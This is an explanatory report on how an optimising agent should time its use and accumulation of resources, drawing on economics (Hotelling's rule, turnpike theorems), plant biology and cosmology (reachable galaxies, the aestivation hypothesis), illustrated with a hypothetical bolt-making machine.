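Diminishing returns affect timing only if they apply to each step separately. A machine whose utility depends only on the final number of bolts has no reason to prefer one schedule to another, even if each extra bolt adds less utility than the last, because its energy yields 100 bolts on any schedule.

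### Hotelling's rule

The economist Harold Hotelling applied similar reasoning to mines and oil wells in 1931. Suppose an owner's profit per tonne, the price minus the cost of extraction, doesn't depend on how much that owner sells. If this profit is rising faster than the owners' discount rate, they all do better to wait. If it is rising more slowly, they all want to sell at once, and the price collapses. As Tannira and Bettencourt explain, the market can settle only if the profit per tonne rises at the discount rate, which is Hotelling's rule. Each owner's payoff is linear in the amount sold, but the price falls as total sales rise, so the market as a whole has diminishing returns.

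The rule is the Euler equation with profit per tonne in place of marginal utility. In the logarithmic example with γ = 0.9, marginal utility rises by about 11% per step, from 0.065 at step 1 to 0.168 at step 10. The University of Oslo's *Optimal Resource Extraction* (2016) shows that a competitive market with no extraction costs depletes a resource just as an ideal planner would if traders have perfect foresight and can trade for delivery at every future date.

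Real markets don't meet those conditions, and *The Hotelling Rule in Non-Renewable Resource Economics* (2020) reports that the rule fails empirical tests as a description of long-run behaviour. This is a reason not to use it to forecast oil prices. The Euler equation still holds for a single agent that knows its stock and its own utility function, because the equation follows from those assumptions.

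### What a deadline changes

An agent with a known deadline uses all its energy by then if using more always adds utility and leftover energy has no value to it. If its plan left a unit unused, it could improve the plan by using that unit at the last step. An agent that cares about what its successor can do after the deadline has a reason to leave some energy.

The agent may use up its stock before the deadline. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre prove in *Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain* that if marginal utility is finite at zero use, an agent that discounts stops at a finite date even with no deadline. Under logarithmic utility, marginal utility grows without limit as use approaches zero, so the machine always keeps something for later. If its reward were ln(1 + c) instead, a step without bolts would score zero rather than minus infinity. Starting with 100 units,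 it would then run out after 25 steps at γ = 0.9 and after 6 steps at γ = 0.5 (calculated for this report).

The more an agent discounts, the less the exact deadline matters. With logarithmic utility and γ = 0.9, the machine uses 15.4 units at the first step if it has 10 steps, 10.05 if it has 50, and 10 if it has no deadline. Without discounting, it uses 10 units if it has 10 steps and 2 if it has 50, and there is no optimal amount if it has no deadline (our calculation). If an agent that doesn't discount misjudges its deadline by a factor of five, its first step will be off by the same factor.

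In 1967, the mathematician and economist David Gale showed that a lone undiscounted agent has no best way to divide a finite stock over an endless future. Mitra and Sorger (2014), in *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players*, summarise his result as "there is always a better way". Any plan that uses a finite stock over endless steps must eventually use less at some step than at an earlier one. Splitting the combined amount equally between those two steps raises the total value, because returns diminish. Only a plan with equal use at every step can't be improved this way, and the only constant amount that a finite stock can supply forever is zero.

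For example, if each step's reward is the square root of the number of bolts made, dividing 100 units equally over n steps scores 10√n. The score is about 32 for 10 steps and 316 for 1,000, and it grows without limit as n increases. The machine is in the same position as Hutter's immortal agent, which keeps waiting for a growing reward.

Economists sometimes use a weaker standard, under which one plan beats another if its running total eventually becomes larger and stays larger. This standard doesn't help here, because the shared-out plan's total still ends up larger. Fabbri, Faggian and Freni (2016), in *Non-existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time*, note that undiscounted growth models can also lack a best plan by this standard. Mitra and Sorger find that the problem can disappear when several agents draw on one stock.

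Some agents need energy to survive, so they choose their own deadline by how fast they spend it. Koopmans (1974), in *Proof for a Case where Discounting Advances the Doomsday*, considers a population that needs a minimum amount of a resource each year and dies out when the stock is gone. Without discounting, the best plan is to use a constant amount above the minimum, giving up some years of survival to make the remaining years better. With discounting, use starts higher and falls to that same amount just as the stock runs out, which happens sooner at higher discount rates.

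Discounting can make an agent use up its energy much sooner. Suppose a machine needs 1 unit a year to run and gets a yearly reward of √(c − 1) from using c units. Its 100 units could keep it running for 100 years, but its best plan without discounting is to use 2 a year and last 50. At a discount rate of 5% a year, it starts by using nearly 10 units a year and lasts about 22 years (calculated for this report). The machine values survival only for the rewards it collects while running, so discounting those rewards gives it less reason to ration its energy.

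### The risk of losing the stock

A machine that might lose its stored energy has a reason to use it sooner, because a constant risk of destruction works like discounting. Llavador and colleagues apply this to a planner who divides a fixed stock among generations and adds up the utility of everyone who lives. If humanity has a chance p of dying out at each date, the planner's discount factor is 1 − p, even if the planner doesn't favor earlier people.

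Llavador and colleagues consider this the best justification for discounting between generations, but say it supports only discount factors very close to 1. They endorse the annual factor of 0.999 used in the Stern Review, a 2007 report on the economics of climate change, and reject the 0.985 used by the economist William Nordhaus. With logarithmic utility and no deadline, an agent using 0.999 would have half of a fixed stock left after about 690 years, and one using 0.985 after about 46 years (calculated for this report).

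They also prove that the same plan is best if the planner cares only about the worst-off generation that ever lives. In this problem, the best plan never gives a later generation more than an earlier one, so the last generation to live is always among the worst off. Its expected utility is the same discounted sum multiplied by p, and multiplying by p doesn't change which plan is best.

For the bolt machine, a constant chance of losing the whole store has the same effect as multiplying γ by the chance of keeping it. This assumes the machine can't change the risk and its plan doesn't affect the value of what happens after the loss. A steady leak has a different effect. The table shows the share of remaining energy the machine uses at each step with γ = 0.9 and no deadline, as calculated for this report.

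| θ | No losses | 5% chance of losing everything at each step | 5% of saved energy leaks away at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.0% | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 10.0% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 7.5% | 2.7% |

The chance of total loss speeds up energy use in every row. The leak speeds up use when θ is below 1, has no effect on the share at θ = 1, and slows use when θ is above 1. A leak makes saving less productive, but it also leaves less energy for later steps, and a machine whose returns diminish quickly saves more to compensate.

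The chance of discovering a new energy source can also hasten depletion. In *Optimal resources usage*, Bondarev (2018) considers an economy that may make such a discovery at any time. If the discovery would make the old stock and equipment worthless, the chance of it adds to the discount rate, and the economy should extract faster until then. But if the old stock and equipment would keep their full value, then under Bondarev's formula, the economy has no reason to speed up.

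### A stock of unknown size

An agent may not know how much energy it has. *How to eat a cake of unknown size* (Kumar, 2005) studies an agent that knows only the probabilities of different stock sizes and learns the actual size when the stock runs out. How fast it uses the stock depends on the hazard, which is roughly the chance that the next unit will be the last, given that the stock has lasted so far. Except perhaps during an initial phase, use generally falls over time if the hazard rises as the agent uses more, stays constant if the hazard is constant, and rises if the hazard falls.

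Take an agent whose reward is the square root of its rate of use, with a discount rate of 10% a year. If it knows it has 100 units, it starts by using 20 a year, and its use then falls continuously at 20% a year. If it knows only that the expected size of the stock is 100 units and the hazard is constant, it uses 10 a year until the stock runs out (both calculated from Kumar's formulas). Until then, it always expects another 100 units, however much it has used, so it has no reason to change its rate.

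The uncertain agent is more cautious at first, but after about three and a half years it uses energy faster than the other agent. Kumar proves that for utility functions of this type, and a hazard that only rises or only falls, any extra caution is limited to an initial phase. When the hazard is constant, expecting more energy doesn't make the stock last longer on average, because an agent that expects twice as much uses it twice as fast.

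Kumar considers a constant hazard unrealistic if the stock has a maximum possible size, because the chance of running out should grow as the agent's total use approaches that maximum. The energy within reach in a finite universe has such a maximum, so the rising hazard applies, and use falls towards zero, as it does for a known stock.

Agents can also learn about a stock without using it. *Optimal Resource Extraction under Distribution Learning and Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (Horst, Qiu and Yang, 2026) models an oil or gas producer that learns both from extraction and from outside information such as geological surveys. As the producer extracts more without running out, it revises the probabilities of all larger stock sizes. This revision multiplies the value of every remaining plan by the same factor, so the plans keep their ranking and the producer is time consistent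 by the definition used here. Horst and colleagues nevertheless describe the problem as time-inconsistent, because the revision breaks the usual link between present and future values.

Under further conditions, they prove that the producer's extraction rate settles at a level set by the hazard at very large stock sizes. The producer chooses a rate a between 0 and 1 and earns a(1 − a), so it would choose 0.5 if its stock could never run out. This report calculates that the long-run extraction rate is about 0.41 if the hazard per unit settles at the same number as the discount rate, and about 0.23 if it settles at ten times that number. A producer that has already extracted a great deal must therefore base its rate on its beliefs about reserves so large that it once thought them unlikely.

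## When it pays to build up resources before using them

An agent whose resources can grow must decide how long to let them grow, as well as how fast to use them. When every unit of output counts equally, the best plan before a deadline is to reinvest everything until a certain date and nothing after it. That date depends on the growth rate, the deadline and the discount rate. For some agents it is the first day, which means they should reinvest nothing.

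The bolt machine now starts with one unit of solar collectors and no stored energy. Each unit of collectors brings in *a* units of energy a year. The machine can use one unit of energy to build another unit of collectors or to make one bolt, but it can't turn collectors back into energy. If all the energy goes into collectors, they multiply at rate *a*, the growth rate of resources. Everything ends at year T, and only bolts have value.

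### Finding the switch with a shadow price

The standard tool for this problem is the maximum principle. The Soviet mathematician Pontryagin and his associates developed it in the 1950s for engineering problems such as steering rockets, according to Groth's *Optimal capital accumulation* (2017). It replaces the choice of a whole plan with a separate choice at each moment by assigning a value to whatever the agent carries forward.

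Here, that shadow price, p, is the number of bolts that one more unit of collectors would add to the final total. Suppose the machine has K units of collectors and reinvests a share s of its energy. It then makes a(1 − s)K bolts a year and adds asK units of collectors, each worth p bolts. At every moment it should choose s to maximise the sum, called the Hamiltonian:

a(1 − s)K + p × asK = aK[1 + s(p − 1)].

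If p is above 1, the sum is largest at s = 1, and if p is below 1, it is largest at s = 0. As Roughan (2016), in *Variational Methods & Optimal Control*, explains, a choice that enters the Hamiltonian linearly goes to one of its limits unless its coefficient is exactly zero. Engineers call such a plan "bang-bang". To find when the machine switches, work backwards from the deadline, first without discounting:

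1. At the deadline, collectors are worthless, so p = 0.
2. Shortly before it, p is still below 1, so the machine only makes bolts. An extra unit of collectors yields *a* bolts a year for the time left, so p = a(T − t).
3. This price reaches 1 when 1/a years are left, and that is when the machine switches.
4. Before the switch, an extra unit of collectors builds further collectors, so p is higher the earlier the date. It never falls back to 1, so there is only one switch.

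A unit of collectors takes a time of 1/a to bring in the energy used to build it. A machine with no more time than that never builds collectors.

With a discount rate ρ, a bolt made u years later has weight e to the power −ρu. An extra unit of collectors that makes bolts until the deadline is then worth (a/ρ)(1 − e^(−ρ(T − t))) bolts now. Setting this equal to 1 gives the time left at the switch:

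−ln(1 − ρ/a)/ρ.

This time is longer than 1/a, so an impatient machine stops building sooner. If ρ is at least a, the machine never builds, because even if the collectors built with one bolt lasted forever, they would be worth only a/ρ bolts, which is at most one.

### A hundred years of growth at 10%

Suppose a is 0.1 per year and T is 100 years. A machine that makes bolts from the start produces 0.1 a year, or 10 in total. Without discounting, the best plan is to build collectors for 90 years, reaching about 8,100 units, and then make about 810 bolts a year for the last ten years. The table, calculated for this report, shows how discounting changes the plan.

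| Discount rate | Years of production | Year of the switch | Bolts made by year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 90.0 | 8,100 |
| 0.05 | 13.9 | 86.1 | 7,630 |
| 0.09 | 25.6 | 74.4 | 4,360 |
| 0.099 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 980 |
| 0.1 or more | 100 | 0 | 10 |

Moderate impatience makes little difference. A discount rate of 5%, half the growth rate, brings the switch forward by less than four years. Most of the change comes as the discount rate gets close to the growth rate.

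A shorter deadline lowers the discount rate above which building is not worthwhile. With 20 years to go, the machine builds nothing if its discount rate is above about 8%. A shorter deadline also reduces the gain from building. Without discounting, the best 20-year plan makes 2.7 bolts, compared with 2 from producing from the start, and each additional ten years multiplies the best plan's output by about 2.7 (both results calculated here).

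At a discount rate of 5%, the machine's effective horizon, the period containing 99% of the discount weight, is 92 years. But if the deadline were 1,000 years away, the machine would still reinvest everything for the first 986 years, because its collectors grow faster than its discount weights shrink (worked out here).

The machine needs a production phase because its collectors are assumed to be permanent. If it could melt them down and recover all their energy, it would build collectors until the last moment and then make about 22,000 bolts at once (calculated for this report). It would do this however short the deadline, as long as its discount rate was below *a*. The deadline threshold of 1/*a* therefore applies to resources that yield their value slowly, such as factories, but not to those an agent can spend all at once, such as money.

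### Wear and diminishing returns

*Solution to an Open Question about Optimal Economic Growth Models* (Huong, Kaya and Yen, 2023) completes the solution of an equivalent problem for a whole economy. The model adds a growing labour force, which dilutes the capital available to each worker. Wear has the same effect on the machine. If collectors wear out at rate σ, the formula for the switch still holds with ρ + σ in place of ρ. A machine with a 5% discount rate and collectors that wear out at 4% a year therefore switches with 25.6 years left, as does one with a 9% discount rate and no wear.

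Earlier work had settled what happens when the growth rate *a* is above or below ρ + σ, but not when they are equal. Huong and colleagues prove that the agent never invests in that case, though one might expect it to be indifferent and perhaps to switch back and forth endlessly. With a deadline, a unit of investment at that growth rate always returns slightly less than was put in.

The switch is sudden only if every bolt counts equally. In *Optimal Economic Growth Models with Nonlinear Utility Functions*, Huong, Yao and Yen study the case where each extra unit consumed at a given moment adds less value than the last. They find that the share of income reinvested then falls gradually to zero. Without wear, the final phase of no reinvestment is exactly as long as it is when every bolt counts equally.

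For example, if the machine's reward at each moment is the square root of its rate of production, with no discounting, it reinvests 97% of its energy in year 60, 77% in year 80, 56% in year 85 and nothing from year 90 onward. It makes about 6,080 bolts instead of 8,100, with about a third of them made before year 90 (calculated for this report). A preference for steady output therefore makes the switch from reinvestment to production more gradual but barely changes the early decades.

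### A ceiling on what the agent can gather

Suppose there is room for only 1,000 units of collectors. Without discounting, the machine still reinvests everything at first, but it reaches that limit near year 69. It then makes 100 bolts a year for the remaining 31 years, for a total of about 3,090. Ten more years would add 1,000 bolts, rather than multiplying the total by 2.7 as they would without the limit (calculated for this report).

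The ceiling also makes the machine's discount rate matter less. Without a ceiling, machines with discount rates of 0, 5% and 9% switch at different dates, all later than year 69. They follow identical plans once the ceiling is imposed, as does any machine with a discount rate up to about 9.4% (calculated for this report), because each would build up more than 1,000 units if it could and therefore takes the fastest route to that limit.

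Camacho, Ruan and Zou (2025), in *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction*, analyse a ceiling with no deadline. Capital grows in proportion to itself up to a fixed maximum and wears out at a constant rate, and returns to consumption diminish. They find three kinds of behaviour. For a machine with a square-root reward, a gross growth rate of 10% and 4% wear, their formulas give these ranges:

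- Below a discount rate of 6%, the machine builds up to the ceiling in finite time and stays there.
- From 6% to 8%, it replaces only part of what wears out, or exactly all of it at 6%. At 7%, its stock shrinks by 2% a year.
- At 8% or more, it invests nothing, and its stock shrinks by the full 4% a year.

At the ceiling, the economy has the highest consumption it can sustain forever, which economists call the golden rule. An agent that discounts the future still reaches this level, but later. Camacho and colleagues point out that economists had thought such an agent could never reach it. With a square-root reward and a net growth rate of 10%, a machine that starts at a thousandth of the ceiling reaches it after about 77 years at a discount rate of 1%, 105 years at 6% and 357 years at 9% (calculated here from their equation).

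This result relies on growth continuing at full speed until it hits the limit. If the machine instead uses the best sites first, K units of collectors might bring in 0.1K(1 − K/1,000) units of energy a year. With no deadline, no wear and equally valuable bolts, it builds until the yearly return on one more unit falls to its discount rate. It stops at 450 units with a discount rate of 1%, 250 with 5% and 50 with 9% (calculated here). Economists call this stopping point the modified golden rule. When returns fall gradually, more patient agents build more before they stop. Under a hard limit, agents with different discount rates can all stop at the same size.

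Resources are also worth building up only if they limit output. In Roughan's fishing example, the boat's maximum daily catch limits output. As long as the fish last until the end, more fish would not raise the catch, so their shadow price is zero and the best plan is to fish at the maximum rate from the first day.

### When a small stock isn't worth saving

Growth can also speed up as a stock gets larger. A fish population may need a certain density to breed well, and a factory may need a minimum size. Kamihigashi and Roy (2004), in *Dynamic Optimization with a Nonsmooth, Nonconvex Technology*, analyse such cases when every unit of output is equally valuable, there is no deadline and growth has an upper limit. They prove that the best plan either runs the stock down towards zero or brings it to a positive steady level in finite time.

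Whether the best plan preserves a stock or runs it down depends on how much an extra unit of stock grows, compared with 1/γ, the inverse of the discount factor. If an extra unit always grows by a smaller factor than 1/γ, the best plan runs down a stock of any size. If an extra unit grows by a larger factor than 1/γ whenever the stock is small, the best plan never lets the stock disappear. If growth is too slow in small stocks but fast enough in larger ones, there is a critical size. The best plan preserves a stock above this size and may run down one below it.

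Suppose γ is 0.9, so growth must exceed 11% a step to be worthwhile in itself. A stock of energy grows by 5% a step while it is below 10 units and by 50% between 10 and 20 units. Extra energy beyond 20 units hardly grows. The machine can spend the stock at any time. If it starts with 1.5 units, it spends them all on bolts immediately, but if it starts with 2, it makes no bolts for more than 30 steps while it builds the stock up to 20 units, then makes 10 bolts a step forever. Building up the stock first becomes the better choice when the machine starts with more than about 1.8 units (worked out here).

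The second machine spends decades investing at a growth rate below its own threshold, because its rate will be far higher once it reaches 10 units. Whether an agent accumulates therefore depends on the best growth rate it can reach soon enough, rather than on its current rate.

Kamihigashi and Roy also note that without the upper limit, there is no best plan if a stock of any size grows by the same factor and that factor exceeds 1/γ. The agent can always do better by waiting one more step. Hutter's immortal agent has the same problem, but here it affects even an agent that discounts. A deadline or an upper limit removes the problem.

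### Turnpike theorems

The 90 years of building don't depend on what the machine wants to make. If it wanted glass beads and could make ten with each unit of energy, every total would be ten times as large and the plan would stay the same. If it wanted as many collectors as possible at the end, it would build for the same 90 years and then keep building. In a plan lasting 1,000 years, all three machines would behave identically for the first 990.

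Economists have studied this pattern since the 1950s. Paul Samuelson and his co-authors compared growth to a journey on a turnpike, an American toll motorway, "paralleled by a network of minor roads" (quoted in Trélat and Zuazua, 2025, *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*). The minor roads may be quicker for a short trip, but on a long one it is quicker to get to the motorway and stay on it until near the destination, even if this adds some distance at each end.

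Samuelson and his co-authors argued that, in an economy with several kinds of capital, a planner should spend the middle of a long plan with whatever mix of equipment grows fastest, even if it wants a different mix at the end. By this reasoning, an agent that wants to make bolts and one that wants to make beads would both start by building solar collectors, and would leave presses and furnaces until late.

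In many later theorems, the turnpike is a steady state instead of a path of fastest growth. In Groth's version, for an economy with diminishing returns, this steady state is the modified golden rule. If the planning period is long, the best path from any starting stock of capital to any required final stock stays close to it for most of the period. An economy that starts with little capital and needs little at the end still builds up a great deal in between, because the extra consumption from later running the capital down outweighs the consumption given up early on.

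Trélat and Zuazua prove a precise version for linear systems in which the cost grows with the square of the distance from a target. At time t, the gap between the best plan and the turnpike is at most a constant multiple of

e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T − t)).

The rate ν doesn't depend on the length of the plan or on where it begins and ends. If ν is 0.1 a year, this expression is about 0.013 halfway through a 100-year plan and about 0.00009 halfway through a 200-year one (calculated here). An agent can therefore follow a nearly optimal plan by going to the turnpike, staying there, and leaving in time to reach the required end. The time spent away from the turnpike stays below a fixed bound however long the plan lasts. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) treats this as the defining feature of the phenomenon.

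One example is a fishery whose owner chooses how hard to fish and places no value on the fish left at the end. The starting density is 0.5, 2.5 or 4.5, and the deadline differs slightly between cases. In each case, the best plan moves to the same density, calculated as 2.75, holds it there, and departs from it just before the end.

These theorems support a limited form of instrumental convergence. Agents with different final aims will share the middle part of their plans if they have enough time and face the same costs and rewards along the way. In Trélat and Zuazua's theorem, only the starting and final states vary. The turnpike depends on what the agent values throughout. A machine whose goal was to have exactly ten collectors at every moment would have its turnpike at ten collectors and no reason to build thousands.

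Agents with the same goal don't always reach the same turnpike. *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026) studies problems in which the steady state depends on the starting point, and notes that sometimes no single steady state attracts every optimal path. For example, of the machines that started with 1.5 and 2 units of energy, one used up its stock and the other built a permanent one.

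### Annual plants solve the same problem

A plant that lives for one season faces the same choice as the bolt machine. It can use the products of photosynthesis to grow more leaves and roots, which speed up later growth, or to make flowers and seeds, which don't. Only seeds contribute to the next generation, and the plant must produce them before the season ends. The ecologist Cohen modelled this choice in 1971.

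*Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?* (Johansson and Bolmgren, 2019) uses a closely related model, with the same equations as the undiscounted machine but with seeds in place of bolts. The best plan is to grow only leaves and roots at first, and then make only seeds. The plant should switch when its growth rate, added up over the rest of the season, equals 1. If the growth rate is a constant *a*, the switch should come 1/*a* before the season ends, so a plant that can grow by 5% a day should flower 20 days before the end.

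The losses from reproducing early compound over time. *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants*, a review of reproductive allocation models, explains that making seeds early slows a plant's growth and leaves it with a smaller body to make later ones. In models where energy converts into growth or seeds at fixed rates, it is always best to switch completely from growth to reproduction.

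A plant can time its flowering correctly with a simple trigger, without calculating shadow prices. Many plants flower once the season's temperatures so far add up to a certain total. Johansson and Bolmgren show that this rule is optimal if growth rises in proportion to temperature and the total for the whole season is the same every year. For example, if the growth rate summed over the season comes to 5, a plant that flowers when the sum reaches 4 always has exactly 1 left.

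The rule fails when the total changes. If a warm year brings the total to 6, the plant should flower at 5, but the rule still makes it flower at 4. By this report's calculation, it then produces about a quarter fewer seeds than it could. An agent that follows a habit suited to its usual deadline can therefore appear to plan perfectly as long as the deadline stays the same.

The parallel weakens when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the bolt machine's deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between year 80 and year 120. The machine maximises its expected number of bolts by switching when its expected remaining time falls to ten years, at year 100. It then has an even chance of making no bolts, but its expected output is about 11,000, more than the 8,100 it would make with a known deadline at year 100 (calculated for this report).

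Natural selection doesn't favour that gamble, because a lineage that leaves no offspring in one bad year can't benefit from the good ones. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* models colonies that first raise workers and then the males and queens that reproduce. As the length of the season becomes less predictable, the best colonies switch earlier, but they still switch all at once unless the variation is large. In that case, they do better by raising workers and reproductive insects together for a time, which protects them against complete failure.

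## How much a finite universe offers and how long to wait for it

An agent that keeps building collectors eventually runs out of places to put them. If it can travel between galaxies, the accelerating expansion of space limits how many of these places it can reach. A spacecraft that leaves today can reach only some of the galaxies now in view, and one that leaves later can reach fewer. An agent that doesn't discount therefore has a reason to claim distant resources early. Researchers disagree about whether it should also use them early.

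### What lies within reach

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) defines the "affectable universe" as everything that a signal leaving Earth today could ever reach. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years containing about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those now observable. Astronomers call its edge the event horizon. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in long-exposure pictures like the Hubble Deep Field now lie beyond that edge.

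Nobody knows how to use most of the matter inside. By Ord's figures, 98% of it is dark matter or very thin gas between galaxies. The amount of energy the rest can supply depends heavily on technology. Stars release less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7%.

An agent that has to bring resources home can go only half as far, because beyond that point not even light could return. Half the radius encloses an eighth of the volume, which contains about 2 billion galaxies. Moving matter also uses matter as fuel. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that an agent gathering everything it could into one supercluster would end up with 7.7% of the mass it could reach, even if it could burn dark matter.

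These limits assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Observations fit that assumption but don't yet exclude the alternatives. In some of these alternatives, the acceleration stops and there is no limit on how many galaxies an agent can reach.

### What it costs to settle other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate the energy needed to send probes to every galaxy within range. In their plan, automated machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They mine the planet and put the material into orbit as mirrors, which power more mining. This is the bolt machine's reinvestment phase on a larger scale. The machines use up the whole planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four, and leave a swarm of mirrors that captures a third of the sun's output.

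Electromagnetic guns then launch the probes. Each probe carries a rocket to slow it down on arrival and a 30-gram self-copying machine, which then starts the process again. The table shows how long the swarm would have to devote all its power to the launches.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Reach (billion light years) | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|
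| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The fastest launches need less energy than those at 80% of the speed of light because Armstrong and Sandberg assume they use antimatter rockets, which cut a probe's mass from 15 tonnes to 5 kilograms. If the copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would take up to 11,400 years, still far less time than the journeys.

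Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency their weakest assumptions. At 99% of light speed, a grain of dust can destroy a probe, so they assume 40 are sent to each galaxy. Their formula suggests that ten times as much dust would cause trouble only far beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, though they say it would make even leaving the Local Group hard. The most distant galaxies would then need about 700 trillion probes each, but the Virgo cluster, 50 million light years away, would need only one or two (calculated for this report).

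The probes in the table coast, and expansion gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. Ord points out that a spacecraft can avoid this by stopping along the way and launching again at full speed. At 50% of light speed, this would roughly double its reach and so give access to about eight times as many galaxies.

### What a year of delay costs

Each year, about three galaxies pass permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the total. The table shows Ord's estimates of how much stays within reach after longer delays.

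| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group |

Ord therefore sees little reason to hurry. A year of preparation is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the spacecraft or the chance of success by more than one part in 5 billion. An agent that does not discount the future would do slightly better by waiting 10 billion years to launch at 99% of light speed than by launching now at 80%, because the faster probes reach more than five times as many galaxies (this report's calculation).

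Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) treats the same trade-off in terms of human lives. He estimates that computers powered by the stars of our supercluster could run 10³⁸ simulated lives a century, so each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ of them. If only biological humans count, the loss is still more than 10 trillion lives a second. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed when developing technology, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. He calculates that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's later figures raise this to about 50 million years.

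Bostrom says that some discounting would not change his conclusion, but the rate has to be small. At a discount rate of 0.0001% a year, a 1% better chance of success is worth a delay of about 10,000 years. At 0.1% it is worth ten years, and at 1% only one (calculated for this report). Bostrom has in mind delays of years or decades, so even at 0.1% the loss from delay can rival the gain in safety. He reaches a similar result for a utilitarian who cares only about people alive today, because she has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age before they can benefit.

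### Gathering early and using late

Although the reachable region shrinks, most of the resources an agent has already claimed remain available. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass in its lifetime. An agent that can convert matter into energy by other means therefore loses little by letting its stars burn. If it can use only starlight, it has reason to use the light as it arrives, because it can't recover light that escapes into space.

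A bolt-making machine that doesn't discount the future and aims only to maximize its final number of bolts should claim matter early and use it when each unit of energy can produce the most bolts. Sandberg and colleagues argue that an agent trying to compute as much as possible would get the most computation from each unit of energy in the very distant future.

Their argument rests on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

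E = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat and k is Boltzmann's constant. The coldest surroundings widely available are the cosmic background radiation, now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero (2.7 K). At that temperature, one joule can erase at most about 4 × 10²² bits (calculated here). The background cools as space expands, so the same joule will erase more bits later.

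The cooling stops in about 1.4 trillion years, when the background reaches the temperature of the event horizon's own faint radiation, about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A joule will then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy, could then power more computation than the whole observable universe could now. Sandberg and colleagues also give an earlier date, about 270 billion years from now, when the background reaches 10⁻⁸ K. Below that temperature, quantum effects rather than heat cause most memory errors, so further cooling may help less.

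Because the temperature has a floor, the agent doesn't put off its computing forever, unlike Hutter's immortal agent, which never stops putting off its reward. The floor also keeps the total amount of computing finite, since every erasure will always require at least a minimum amount of energy. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* likewise concludes that every civilisation must eventually end in a universe with this kind of expansion.

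Once the background is cold, the agent should also compute slowly, because fast computing warms the computer. Sandberg and colleagues find that the number of erasures an agent can make before a deadline grows with the fourth root of the time available. Having 10,000 times as long would allow ten times as much computation.

Waiting of this kind is called aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and has been proposed as a possible reason why astronomers see no aliens. Old civilisations might have claimed large regions and then gone quiet. If so, astronomers should find signs that something is preventing matter from escaping galaxies. The hypothesis also requires civilisations that can coordinate internally and defend what they have claimed while they sleep.

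### The case against waiting for the cold

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that energy is the wrong thing to count. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it has to erase only the errors that build up. Sandberg and colleagues accept this, but the two groups disagree about what erasing the errors requires.

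Erasing a bit means moving entropy, or disorder, somewhere else, so the agent needs a system that can take in more entropy. A system's negentropy is the gap between its present entropy and the most it could hold at the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the cosmic background.

Suppose the agent has a hot body and a cold one.

1. It lets heat flow from the hot body to the cold one through an ideal engine, which produces work.
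2. The work drives a device that moves the entropy of the error bits into the colder body.
3. This continues until the two bodies reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased equals the negentropy the agent started with, measured in bits.

No heat enters the cosmic background, so its temperature makes no difference. The agent can do all this today without giving up any later gain from the cold.

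Bennett and colleagues then construct a model in which waiting does help. It has a memory full of errors, an endless heat bath that cools over time, and an energy store that can do a lot of work but can't absorb entropy. All the entropy must go into the bath, so each erasure takes kT ln 2 of work, and an agent that waits for the bath to cool can do more erasures with the energy in its store. They argue that the real universe is nothing like this, because it is full of objects at different temperatures that can absorb entropy from one another.

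By their account, waiting starts to pay only when two conditions hold. The agent must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to prevent wasteful heat flows. It must also have used that matter until everything is at one temperature. The only difference left is then between the agent's matter, at temperature T₀, and the colder background at T. If the matter's heat capacity C is constant, the number of bits this difference can erase is

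(C / k ln 2) × (T₀/T − 1 − ln(T₀/T)).

With matter at 300 K, an agent that waits for the background to cool from 3 K to 0.03 K can perform about 106 times as many erasures as it could at 3 K (calculated here). An agent that erases what it can at 3 K, and then uses each small temperature difference as it appears, gains almost no further erasures.

Even then, the agent could put off waiting. Bennett and colleagues suggest building a large insulated container that traps some of the background radiation, then running an engine between the radiation and the warmer matter. The trapped radiation absorbs the entropy, and the agent can repeat the process as long as it finds more matter for containers. The cooling of the universe therefore gives the agent a reason to take control of even cold, inert matter.

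Bennett and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to any activity that moves matter into a chosen arrangement, such as making bolts, with friction taking the place of computing errors. If a machine can make bolts almost without friction and store the waste heat in its own matter, it also has no reason to wait for the universe to cool.

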